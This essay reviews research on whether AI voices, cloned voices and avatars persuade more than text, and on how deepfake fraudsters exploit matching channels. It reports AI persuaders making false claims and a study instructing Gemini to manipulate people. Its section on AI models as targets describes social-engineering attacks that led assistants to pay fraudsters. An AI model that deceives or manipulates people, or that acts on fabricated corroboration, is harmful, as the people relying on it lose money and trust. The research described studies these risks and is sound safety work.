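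The researchers randomly assigned each AI one of eight strategies. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies based on psychology, moral reframing (appealing to the other person's values) and deep canvassing (relying on sympathetic listening and personal stories), did worse than that simple instruction. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

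That figure is a correlation, because the researchers randomised the strategies but not the number of claims. The 2026 study in which AI beat expert humans came closer to a direct test. Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI persuaders write as briefly and as slowly as elite competitive debaters.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Persuasion compared with unrestricted AI |
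|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Debaters coached on the AI's methods | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | less than 1 | – |

The restriction cut the number of claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and removed the AI's entire advantage over the coached debaters. It also made the AI seem 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale. So in typed conversation, the unrestricted AI was more persuasive even though it seemed less human.

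Typed conversation can also change what people do with their money. In another experiment by the same team, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. They gave nearly 15 pence more after chatting with an AI than after chatting with professional fundraisers, but the difference was no longer detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

Neither team aimed to study deception, but some of what the AI told people was false. In the 2025 experiments, telling one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. In the 2026 study, a persuader's share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with people's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

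The 2025 study included one deliberately deceptive condition, in which the researchers told a model to use fabricated information. The model was not significantly more persuasive under this instruction than under the ordinary instruction to provide facts. However, the deceptive instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying makes a model more persuasive.

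A fraudster selling worthless shares may benefit more from a chatbot that can produce dozens of plausible claims about the company than from a warm voice. Whether a voice would add anything depends on what the target gains or loses by listening instead of reading.

### What speech might add and what it might cost

A voice can stress important words and sound confident or concerned. It can also create social presence, the sense of dealing with another person, and a visible face may strengthen that sense. People who feel it may be more inclined to trust the speaker, or find it more awkward to refuse.

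Social presence does not always lead to persuasion. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) cites an experiment in which giving an agent a body increased presence but did not reliably lead people to choose healthier snacks. Hackenburg's team cites another in which skilled, non-judgmental listening made video conversations no more persuasive. The benefits of a voice may also wear off. *Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which voice chatbots at first reduced loneliness more than text chatbots did, but their advantage shrank with prolonged use.

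The main drawback of speech is that it is slower than reading. The unrestricted AI made roughly one claim for every 52 words. If a synthetic voice speaks 150 words a minute and a person reads 250, ten minutes of listening would contain about 29 claims and ten minutes of reading about 48.

We can estimate roughly what that would cost. In the 2026 data, persuasion rose approximately with the logarithm of the number of claims, and the cut from 37 claims to 12 went with a loss of 4.2 points. If the number of claims were the whole cause, the loss from going from 48 to 29 would be

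4.2 × ln(48/29) / ln(37/12) ≈ 1.9 percentage points.

A voice would have to make up those two points by being more persuasive in other ways. That is a smaller handicap than the researchers gave the restricted AI, since a debater who takes 95 seconds to write 54 words produces only 34 words a minute. If the spoken and written versions are the same short message, a listener takes longer than a reader but hears all the same claims.

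### An AI voice compared with a human voice

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes persuasion tests with more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close. Participants heard a recorded clip of the AI or a human, or had a spoken conversation with one of them. OpenAI then measured how much their hypothetical party preferences shifted.

| | AI voice | Human voice | AI effect as a share of human effect |
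|---|---|---|---|
| Audio clip, immediately | 6.1% | 7.8% | 78% |
| Conversation, immediately | 5.7% | 8.9% | 65% |
| Audio clip, one week later | −0.7% | 1.2% | – |
| Conversation, one week later | 0.8% | 1.8% | – |

This comparison measured GPT-4o against people at spoken persuasion. Because both spoke, it does not show whether speaking made GPT-4o more persuasive. The AI's smaller effect could have come from its words, its delivery or both.

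OpenAI also tested GPT-4o's text and rated it a medium risk for persuasion, while rating the voice a low risk. These ratings don't show that the text was more persuasive, because the text and voice tests measured different outcomes and used different human standards. In the text tests, people gave opinions on political topics after reading AI-written articles or using a chatbot, and OpenAI compared the results with those of articles by professional writers.

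In the immediate results, humans had more effect in conversation than in a recorded clip, as expected. Surprisingly, the AI did not, even though GPT-4o had gained a good deal from being able to respond in typed chat. Perhaps it was worse at using that advantage aloud. But OpenAI published no margins of error with these figures, and the 0.3-point gap between the AI's two formats could easily be chance.

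These figures are also more than two years old, and newer models may do much better. In the 2025 text experiments, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8.

The tests involved political persuasion, not fraud. OpenAI's outside testers got the model to repeat false information and conspiracy theories aloud, and some worried that an emotional delivery would make these more convincing. OpenAI responded by citing its persuasion tests, but those measured shifts in party preference, not whether people believed false statements.

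A newer model, GPT-5, has also persuaded people by voice in a small experiment. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had it argue against people's views on claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". Both the 24 people who used audio and the 32 who used text changed their minds more than people who chatted about something unrelated. The researchers did not compare the two formats directly, and the audio group could also read a transcript.

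### The same AI as text, voice and avatar

Albrecht and colleagues compared three versions of one AI character. Their 92 participants, aged 18 to 40, described their lives and hopes and uploaded a photograph. The system aged the photograph by 30 years, and the language model Claude 4 played the participant's future self, with invented memories of a career and family. A control group talked to an AI with a neutral voice and face. The table shows how much more each version changed people's feelings about their future selves than the control did, with standard errors in parentheses.

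| Version | What participants saw and heard | Connection to future self | Vividness of future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Aged portrait and typed replies | 0.60 (0.21) | 0.86 (0.25) |
| Voice | Still portrait and a clone of their own voice | 0.76 (0.20) | 0.88 (0.26) |
| Avatar | Animated portrait and a clone of their own voice | 0.74 (0.24) | 1.08 (0.27) |

None of the differences between the three versions was significant. Participants also rated them about equally persuasive and trustworthy.

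Even the text version showed a face, so this experiment compares a portrait with text, a portrait with a voice, and a moving portrait with a voice. The moving portrait's lips are synchronised with the speech, but it also adds movement and expression. No version had badly synchronised lips, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of synchronisation.

The groups were too small to show that the formats work equally well. With 23 people in each, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.85 standard deviations or more, which is very large for this kind of research. The avatar increased connection to the future self by an estimated 0.14 points more than text did. If the standard error of that difference was similar to those in the table, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.6. The results are therefore consistent with the avatar having half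 the effect of text or twice the effect.

The format also changed what people talked about. In the text version, 53% of messages concerned careers and business, while the voice and avatar conversations were more often about the meaning of life and hopes for the future. Wittenberg and colleagues used recorded political clips, so they could give viewers and readers the same words. In a live conversation, people reply differently to a voice than to text, and the AI then replies differently to them, so any effect of the channel includes the effect of those different words.

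The larger study by Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn did find an advantage for avatars. They randomly assigned 576 Americans to one of six conditions. Four groups each talked with a different animated-looking avatar: a beluga whale, the climate activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a chatbot, and a sixth had no conversation. Before and after, everyone chose between two versions of each of four products, one with less packaging.

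| Condition | Rise in low-packaging choices (out of 4) | Adjusted difference from no conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 0.57 | – |
| Text chatbot | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Unnamed woman | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Emma Watson | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Beluga whale | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Greta Thunberg | 1.07 | 0.61 |

The best comparison is between the unnamed woman and the chatbot, because both were ordinary, anonymous characters with similar instructions and the same facts. The woman led people to make 0.40 more low-packaging choices than the chatbot did, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.67. But she had a face and a synthetic voice, and people spoke to her instead of typing. Any of these differences could have caused the result, as could the fit between them.

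The four avatars did not differ significantly from one another, although a human voice matches a whale much less naturally than it matches a woman. This suggests that an avatar can work without a natural pairing of face and voice. But it is weak evidence about mismatches, because viewers expect a cartoon animal to speak with a human voice and would not take it as a sign of fabrication.

On a seven-point scale, participants rated the unnamed woman and the chatbot equally credible, with an average of 4.69 each, and almost equally trustworthy, at 4.62 for the woman and 4.57 for the chatbot. An avatar can apparently change people's choices without seeming more trustworthy, so an experiment that measured only trust would have missed this effect.

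### Why the two avatar studies can both be right

In the MIT avatar study, the unnamed woman's advantage over the chatbot was about 0.4 standard deviations, after adjustment for people's earlier choices. *Future You* found no significant difference, but with 23 people per group it had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it would usually have missed the same advantage.

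*Future You* also measured feelings about oneself, while the avatar study measured choices between pictures of products that nobody had to buy. The avatar study's other results look more like those of *Future You*. Neither spoken nor typed conversations made people significantly more willing to donate to a climate cause or share information about the climate than having no conversation. The unnamed woman also did not change environmental attitudes significantly more than the chatbot did. The researchers had planned to compare avatars with non-embodied conditions, but they had not listed the individual comparisons with the chatbot in advance.

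The text chatbot in the avatar study was also an unusually weak persuader. It had no detectable effect on product choices, whereas the typed persuaders in the political experiments moved opinions by around ten points. Its instructions called for short replies, allowed it to compare refills with ordinary packaging once, and otherwise let it give figures only when asked. The same limits applied to the avatars, so the comparison was fair, but they prevented the text chatbot from supplying many facts, which is text's greatest strength. The result shows that an avatar can be more persuasive than a text chatbot that offers few facts, but a chatbot free to make 37 claims might have done better.

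About two months later, 287 participants returned. Only those who had talked to the whale still made significantly more low-packaging choices than the group with no conversation. For those who had talked to the unnamed woman, the estimated difference was 0.26, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.76, so the effect could have disappeared or persisted in full. Some participants had a second conversation in the meantime, so it is impossible to say how long the effect of the first one lasted.

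Neither study tested deception. *Future You* used invented memories, but they were based on a photograph and life story that participants had supplied. Participants in the avatar study were told that its versions of Thunberg and Watson were AI simulations that neither woman had endorsed.

### Speech that fits the conversation

Few experiments have varied how well an AI voice fits with anything else, but several compare voices that differ in quality or in how well they suit the conversation. *Is voice really persuasive?*, a preregistered experiment from 2022, shows why quality matters. In it, 450 people used a virtual assistant that communicated by text, by voice, or by voice with the conversation also displayed in writing. Participants found the text assistant more human-like than either voice assistant, which improved their attitudes to the brand and intention to buy.

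Voice also took more mental effort, which seems to have made people more aware that the assistant was trying to persuade them. We might expect the opposite if effort left people with less attention for spotting sales tactics. The result fits the fluency account better, since the format that was easier to follow was also more persuasive. The written display gave people identical content in two channels, but it made the assistant seem less human than text alone did.

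The voice in that experiment may not have been good enough. Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*, tested a voice whose prosody (its rhythm, stress and intonation) suited what the user already knew. For example, if a customer asks which camera is lightest, a natural answer stresses the camera's name, but if the customer asks what is good about that camera, the answer stresses "lightest". A synthetic voice that stresses the wrong word is understandable but sounds as if it is answering a different question.

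In one experiment, 212 people talked to an agent that recommended a camera by text, in a standard voice or in a voice with suitable prosody. The voice with suitable prosody produced a better attitude to the brand than text did. People found that voice more human-like and felt that its recommendation was more personal, and these two perceptions statistically accounted for the difference.

This is a kind of agreement between how a sentence sounds and what it means at that point in the conversation. But the comparison with text changes two things at once, because it adds a voice and also makes that voice fit the context. Only a comparison between the two voices can show the effect of the fit, and even then the voices would differ in quality, because good prosody sounds more natural in general. A cleaner test would use equally natural intonation in both versions and misplace the stress in one.

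Both of these experiments involved ordinary product recommendations, not deceptive ones.

### Voices that fit the message or the occasion

*The Sound of Persuasion* comes closest to varying the agreement between text and voice. In the study, 4,300 people talked by phone with an AI that tried to change their minds about a political topic. The AI had the same instructions in every call, but was randomly assigned a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. This separates the effect of sounding like a man or a woman from the effect of the different arguments that men and women tend to use.

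The two voices were equally persuasive overall, but the female voice was less persuasive when it argued for positions that clashed with stereotypes about women's views.

Listeners did not similarly penalize the male voice for positions that clashed with stereotypes about men. A general preference for consistency should have affected both voices, so prejudice about what women ought to think explains the result better than a dislike of mismatches. The mismatch was also with listeners' expectations, since a woman's voice does not contradict any political opinion the way a cheerful voice contradicts bad news.

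The largest experiments on AI voices used real calls to customers. In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied a chatbot's voices and phrasing in five field experiments totaling 123,946 outgoing calls. They found no single best voice. Gentle and stern tones did better than a flirtatious one, and plain statements did better than questions. Whether the voice sounded young or old made no overall difference.

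Whether the voice sounded male or female mattered only in combination with its emotional tone. This interaction isn't cross-modal agreement, because both cues are in the voice and the callers had no face. The effects also varied with the customer's gender, the product's price, the type of city and whether the call came at a weekend. With so many combinations to compare, some of these patterns could be due to chance, and a company or fraudster would need to retest them before relying on them.

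The field experiments show how someone could find a voice that suits a particular group without any theory of why it works. A fraudster with thousands of phone numbers could try different voices on different groups and keep whichever brought in the most money. But Jia and colleagues studied commercial persuasion, and what sells a product might not work for a request that makes people suspicious.

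### A clone of the listener's own voice

An AI's voice can also be made to resemble the listener's. Schanke, Burtch and Ray tested this in *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust* with a game played for money. Participants phoned a number and read a consent statement aloud, which gave the researchers a recording to clone. Each then decided whether to play with an automated partner. If they agreed, the partner could either take money and leave them nothing, or roll a die that paid both players five times out of six.

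Before deciding whether to play, some participants received a message, usually a promise to roll the die. The message came as text, in a default male voice, or in a clone of the participant's own voice. Participants were most willing to play when they heard the clone. *Digital Lyrebirds*, the later journal version of this research, also found that clones increased trust, partly by making the partner seem similar to the participant. Clearer audio strengthened the effect.

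Telling people that their partner was an AI did not noticeably weaken the effect, but participants in a research game may have assumed they were playing with a computer anyway. Disclosure can matter much more in other settings. Schanke and colleagues describe an experiment with a Chinese loan company's sales calls, in which revealing that the caller was a machine cut loan renewals by almost 80%.

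The partner always kept its promise to roll the die, so the experiment shows that people trusted an honest partner more when it used their own voice, though in some conditions the researchers did not reveal that it was automated. A dishonest partner could presumably also benefit, because participants had to decide before they knew whether it would keep its word.

Cloning the listener's voice changes how similar the speaker is to the listener, not how well text, voice and face agree. The comparison is also flawed because the default voice was always male, so for women the clone changed the speaker's apparent gender as well as making the voice their own.

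Research on human speakers suggests the same. The University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that's powerful — and dangerous* (2026) describes a study in which spokespeople were more persuasive the more closely their voices resembled the listener's. In Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones*, a researcher explains that similarity matters most when people have little else to go on. If so, a familiar voice should help a fraudster more on the phone than on video, where the target can also judge the caller by their face.

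Today's voice clones may also persuade for reasons unrelated to similarity. Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer*, found that listeners rated cloned voices as warmer, more authoritative and more human-like than the original recordings. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand Than Human Voices* (2026) describes research in which clones were easier to understand than the original speakers against background noise. An experiment that compares a person's clone with a standard synthetic voice therefore needs a third voice, cloned from a stranger, to show how much of the effect comes from the resemblance.

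These improvements could make a voice match a face less well. If a fraudster clones a real executive's voice and the clone sounds warmer and more polished than she does, it will match her face and manner less well than her own voice would, yet listeners may trust it more. The conflict would be sharper if an adviser of a different age or sex spoke in a clone of the target's voice, which would fit the listener but not the speaker. The cloning game had no faces, so it can't show whether fitting the listener or fitting the speaker would matter more.

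## When one system produces every channel

Channels that fit together might also persuade because people count each one as a separate piece of evidence. When a caller's words, voice and face all support the same conclusion, they can seem like three independent witnesses, even if one AI system produced all three.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Suppose the fraudster impersonates the target's real adviser on a video call instead of inventing one. The request is unusual, so before she considers how the caller looks or sounds, the target puts the odds that he is genuine at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. She then checks whether his face, his voice and the way he talks about her affairs match her adviser's. A genuine caller passes each check 90% of the time and an impostor 30% of the time, so a pass on any one check triples the odds that he is genuine.

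If the checks are independent, she can multiply:

1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75, or a probability of 6.75/7.75 ≈ 87%.

Independence here means that an impostor who gets the voice right is no more likely than other impostors to get the face right. This was a reasonable assumption when impostors were human, because a good mimic need not look like the person he imitates. It fails when one system generates everything, because an impostor with a good system tends to pass all three checks and one with a bad system tends to fail them all. In the extreme case, anyone who passes one check passes all three, so three passes provide no more evidence than one. The odds are then only 1/4 × 3 = 0.75, a probability of about 43%.

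| How the checks are related | Combined support for "genuine" | Probability that the caller is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27 to 1 | 87% |
| 75% of impostors who pass one check pass the next | 4.3 to 1 | 52% |
| All three repeat one signal | 3 to 1 | 43% |
| Impostors pass as often as genuine callers | 1 to 1 | 20% |

The target sees the same thing in every row. In the last row, the three matches give her no evidence that the person is genuine, because a fake would be just as likely to produce them. Agreement between channels is evidence only to the extent that a fake's channels could have disagreed, so it becomes weaker evidence as fakes improve.

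Even independent checks would show only who is calling, not whether his tip about the takeover is true.

### Correlated errors

The formula for weighting channels by their reliability assumes that their errors are independent. To see what happens otherwise, take two cues whose errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²)/4 = σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

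A second cue halves the variance if it is uncorrelated with the first. With a correlation of 0.5 the variance is still 75% of what one cue would give, with 0.9 it is 95%, and with 1 the second cue adds nothing. Adding more channels doesn't solve the problem, because the variance for n such cues is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, which never falls below ρσ². A hundred cues with a correlation of 0.5 give a slightly higher variance than two independent ones.

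Someone who overlooks the correlation between two equally good cues will still get the right average but will be too sure of it. Correlated cues also match more closely, because the variance of their difference, 2σ²(1 − ρ), shrinks to zero as ρ approaches 1. A person who takes a close match as a sign of reliability will therefore be most confident when the second cue is least useful. Psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this an "illusion of validity" in 1973.

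People's errors about deepfakes seem to be correlated. Pasternak's hearing participants missed far more of the clips with both a fake face and a fake voice than they would have if their errors were independent.

### Do people discount repeated evidence?

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested this with numerical estimates. Participants, mostly students in Bonn, guessed how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate guesses. Four computers each made an unbiased estimate. In one task the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best guess was their average, 7.75.

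One group saw those four numbers. The other saw the first computer's 12, followed by the average of that 12 with each of the remaining estimates: 10.5, 11 and 6. This second group had the same information, because they could work out the original estimates. But anyone who averaged the four messages would count the first computer's estimate too often and answer 9.88. The median answers were 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The two groups' guesses differed significantly in the predicted direction in nine of the ten tasks, even though everyone had been told how the messages were produced and had passed a test on it.

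Enke and Zimmermann also calculated how far each person neglected the overlap, from 0 (full correction) to 1 (no correction). They report these medians for groups of 47.

| What participants saw | Median neglect |
|---|---|
| Four independent estimates | 0.05 |
| Four overlapping messages | 0.68 |
| Four overlapping messages, triple the pay | 0.65 |
| Two computers, two messages that overlap | 0.00 |
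| Two computers, four messages that overlap | 0.25 |

Most people either corrected fully for the overlap or hardly at all, so the median describes few of them well. Tripling the pay made people work longer but didn't improve their answers. Drawing attention to the overlap by alternating independent and overlapping messages helped more, reducing average neglect by about 0.25. The size of the bias is less certain than the main result suggests, because two other groups that saw overlapping messages under slightly different procedures had medians of 0.39 and 0.24.

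Neglect disappeared in the simplest version, but participants could get that version right by copying the second message, which happened to equal the correct answer. The result is therefore weak evidence that people can cope with something as simple as one face and one voice.

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) used written arguments instead of numbers. In each of five experiments, 240 people read either one text on each side of a question or four texts on one side and one on the other. The four texts either cited four different sources or all cited the same one. Participants rated their confidence in the majority's conclusion from 0 to 100. The table shows how much more confident the people who read four texts on one side were than those who read only one on each side.

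| What participants read | Four sources | One source, cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | +12 | +11 |
| The news articles, with a question about sources before the rating | +14 | +11 |
| News reports of a bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

In the first three experiments, repeating one source worked about as well as citing four. Participants could generally identify the sources afterwards, so they had not simply missed the repetition. In the remaining experiment, half the participants said beforehand that several sources were more believable than one. Those people gained 20 points from four sources and 14 from the repeated one, but the difference was not significant. Each group had only about 40 people, though, so they may have discounted the repetition somewhat without the difference reaching significance.

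Relying on a repeated source is sometimes reasonable. If four journalists all choose the same economist, readers may reasonably infer that she is good. Yousif and colleagues used student essays to weaken that inference, but they acknowledge that students might also pick the most persuasive source. The inference doesn't apply to a synthetic voice reading a script, because generating the voice involves no judgment of the script's merits.

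The bear reports show that people can discount repetition when they see why it matters. If only one student saw the bear, four articles quoting that student are still reporting one sighting. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* describes two experiments with mock social media posts. People gave repeated and independent support similar weight when there were few posts, but gave independent support more weight as the number grew. Three channels would be at the low end of that range. In Bonn, by contrast, extra messages made people worse at discounting repetition, perhaps because they had to untangle averages, whereas repeated posts from the same source are easy to recognise.

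None of these experiments included a voice or a face, so their findings may not apply to video calls. Participants were told about the shared source or could see it, while the target of a deepfake doesn't know that one system produced both the face and the voice. If she believes she is talking to her adviser, she is wrong about where the face and voice came from, but her reasoning about correlation could still be sound. The experiments are more relevant to someone who knows or suspects that a video is synthetic and still feels that the voice confirms the face.

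Mileva's experiment also showed little sign of double counting, since people rating faces and voices seemed to average the two. But they were rating how trustworthy someone seemed, and people could still add up the evidence from face and voice when judging who someone is.

### Identity, voice and story in real frauds

In 2024, fraudsters used a deepfake video call to steal from the engineering company Arup. The University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024) reports that an employee in Hong Kong received an email about a confidential transaction, apparently from the company's UK office, and suspected phishing. He dismissed his doubts after a video call with people who looked and sounded like his colleagues. He then sent $25.6 million in 15 transfers, according to Fortune (2024), and discovered the fraud when he checked with the UK head office.

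The email, the chief financial officer's face and voice, and the presence of other colleagues could each seem to confirm the rest, but all of them came from the fraudsters. According to police, everyone on the call except the victim was fake, and the videos were pre-recorded and involved no dialogue with him (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The call therefore can't have persuaded him by answering his questions. Head office could contradict the fraudsters because they did not control it.

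The parts of a fake can support one another even without a face. Nautilus describes how a man phoned Deborah Del Mastro in California, claimed that a drug cartel had kidnapped her adult daughter, and played a short recording of the daughter's panicked voice. Del Mastro wired $5,400. The voice made the story believable, while the story explained the panic and could have excused flaws in the recording, since a terrified person may not sound like herself. Del Mastro learned the truth when she called her daughter, who was at work. In another case, reported in TechRadar's *‘Do not blindly trust voice messages’*, a man in Hong Kong lost $1.27 million to criminals who impersonated his father in AI-generated voice notes.

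Fraudsters can also invent several people who vouch for one another. In November 2026, US authorities charged three people with using AI to impersonate corporate executives and attorneys and steal about $129 million (ABC News, *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that the network used AI-generated voices and faces (Edelson, *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*, 2026), but no court has yet tested any of these allegations. A lawyer's confirmation of an executive's request is not an independent check if the same people control both personas, though it looks like one to the victim.

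Such cases show that people lose money to combined fakes, but not which part of a fake persuaded the victim. The Arup employee was suspicious before the video call and not afterwards, which suggests that the call mattered. But the call introduced faces, voices, several colleagues and the authority of a senior executive together. Nobody can know whether he would have paid after a phone call, or after a video in which the voices fitted the faces badly. His own explanation wouldn't settle this, because people often don't know what persuaded them.

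Some impersonators succeed with much less. Jonathan Ghertler impersonated senior leaders of two investment firms, which cost their portfolio companies more than $1 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York (*Recidivist Defendant Sentenced To Six Years In Prison For Orchestrating Million-Dollar Fraud*). He also posed as a law-firm partner on phone calls with the federal agents investigating him. The prosecutors' summary doesn't mention AI. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* reported that a chief executive had transferred $36.3 million for a fake acquisition after scammers impersonated the company's chairman on WhatsApp. A believable identity and a plausible deal may also explain much of the success of deepfake frauds.

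Known cases are also a poor guide to success rates, because failed attempts rarely make the news. Suppose fraudsters tried deepfake calls on 200 companies and five paid, while 20,000 companies received only emails and 50 paid. Emails would account for ten times as many victims, but the calls would have ten times the success rate (2.5% against 0.25%). If reporters covered only the five deepfake cases because they were more interesting, readers would think deepfake fraud was more common than email fraud. Even if reporters covered every victim, readers couldn't work out the success rates without knowing how many attempts had failed.

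### AI models as targets

Researchers can repeat the same attack on an AI model with and without a particular element, which they can't do with a real fraud. *Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven models acting as personal assistants in a simulated set of apps. Another AI played a fraudster trying to get the assistant to send money or reveal private information. The study ran each of 86 scenarios twice on each model, once with text alone and once with false images, documents, websites, apps or videos added, which gave 602 pairs of results.

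The false content raised the average success rate of attacks from 19.9% to 29.2%. The assistants also carried out more of the relevant checks with the false content (65.1%) than without it (54.7%), but this did not protect them, probably in part because these scenarios restricted independent confirmation. In a family travel scenario, GPT-5.6-Sol found matching details in a screenshot, a brochure, an app and a website, took the match as support for the offer, and paid through the fake app. The attacker had supplied all four sources, so this looks much like the error that people made in the consensus experiments.

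The 9.3-point increase may be an overestimate. He and colleagues say they chose the 86 scenarios at random from the 152 at that level of difficulty. But with false content included, 29.2% of attacks succeeded in the chosen scenarios, compared with only 19.9% across all 152. If both figures come from the same runs, the success rate in the other 66 was about 8%, a gap that is hard to explain by chance. If the sample favoured scenarios in which attacks with false content had already worked, the success rate would have fallen in the text-only runs even if the false content made no difference.

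A harder set of tasks added accomplices, who confirmed the attacker's story when the assistant contacted them. Attacks succeeded in 27.4% of these tasks, compared with 19.9% of tasks one level below. The two sets could differ in other ways, so the accomplices may not explain the whole increase.

Independent checks seem to matter more than spotting fakes, at least for one model. He et al. gave GPT-5.6-Sol five safety rules, including one to verify a requester's identity through an independent channel before any payment. The success rate of attacks on the Chinese-language tasks fell from 34.8% to 10.8%, even though the share of false content the model failed to recognise rose from 50.4% to 63.5%. The same rules helped MiniMax-M3 much less, and attacks on its English-language tasks succeeded slightly more often than before.

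*MMPersuade* (Qiu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion rather than fraud. The researchers presented arguments to six models in 450 scenarios, as text alone, as text with a written description of a picture or video, or as text with the picture or video itself. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model is persuaded sooner and more completely. The table shows some of the results.

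| Model and type of message | Text | Text and description | Text and picture or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, advertising | 0.278 | 0.359 | 0.453 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, advertising | 0.073 | 0.126 | 0.155 |
| GPT-4o, misinformation | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.136 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, misinformation | 0.101 | 0.197 | 0.331 |

Pictures and videos made messages more persuasive to all six models. Part of the gain came from the extra content, because describing the pictures or videos in words often helped too. These descriptions accounted for nearly half of the gain for GPT-4o in advertising but only about an eighth in misinformation. The researchers also reworded the text to suit each picture, so the wording differed between versions. The advertising results came from models playing a character, such as a man choosing between two coffee shops. When GPT-4o instead acted as an assistant that had to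 stick to its user's stated preference, pictures made the messages slightly less persuasive.

Both studies measured a channel effect, because they added content rather than comparing matching content with mismatching content. The tests in *Multimodal-SEA* also had no separate voice channel, so they did not measure whether a voice that fits a face is more convincing.

Neither result can be carried over to people. A model has not spent years learning how a particular colleague talks and moves, so it may miss something that a person would notice. It also has no family to fear for or boss to please, so a familiar voice could affect a person far more than it affects a model. People could therefore be harder or easier to fool than models, and no human participants took the same tests. Even the seven models in *Multimodal-SEA* reacted very differently to the same scenarios. With false content included,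 attacks succeeded 14% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 55% against GPT-5.6-Sol.

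## Testing manipulation beyond text

AI developers already test whether their models can manipulate people, but the most detailed published test used typed conversation. Researchers could adapt its methods to measure what a voice, a face and the agreement between them contribute. They would need a more complicated design and many more participants than most of the experiments described so far.

### Nine studies of typed conversation

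Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a question about public policy, finance or health. They then either chatted with the AI for at least five turns or read cards that argued for one side. For some participants, the researchers gave the AI a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics. For others, they gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

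The finance task resembles the fraudster's share tip. American participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, while the AI argued for one of the funds. Participants could then stake a $1 bonus on their final choice, believing that the bonus might double or halve.

The AI changed more beliefs than the cards did in finance and public policy, and in finance it also led more people to stake their bonus. It was least effective in health, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A test of synthetic voices in one country and on one subject might therefore not predict their effect in other countries or on other subjects.

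The researchers also had another AI model count eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear and false urgency. These appeared in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for them and 8.8% when they did not, yet the two versions often changed beliefs about equally. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, but the AI may have used them more with people who were already resisting, so this doesn't show that such appeals backfire.

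Manipulation would be harder to count in speech, because "You should decide by Friday" can sound like a helpful reminder or a threat, and a transcript wouldn't show the difference. The researchers checked their AI judge against human ratings of written replies, so they would have to repeat that check with recordings for the audio and video research that King announced.

### What developers' safety reports cover

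Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The framework sets capability thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably result.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test against this threshold in which 610 people either used a chatbot or read flashcards. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. As of July 2026, the company's *Frontier Safety* web page listed no safety report for a later model.

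The April update of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still covers manipulation. When the company decides whether a new version of a model needs a full assessment, it considers the channels the model can use, among other factors. Giving a model a voice could therefore lead to a new assessment, though not automatically.

OpenAI moved in the other direction in April 2025, when it downgraded persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, its system for tracking severe risks. Persuasion had been one of the framework's four categories in 2024, when OpenAI judged that GPT-4o's voice did not meaningfully increase the risks it tracked. Fortune (2025) quoted Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, who called the downgrade a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous safety researcher thought OpenAI could reasonably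 handle malicious persuasion through its terms of service, partly because the risk is hard to evaluate before release. Google's experiments show that a developer can measure persuasion in controlled conversations, although they can't show how often criminals would succeed.

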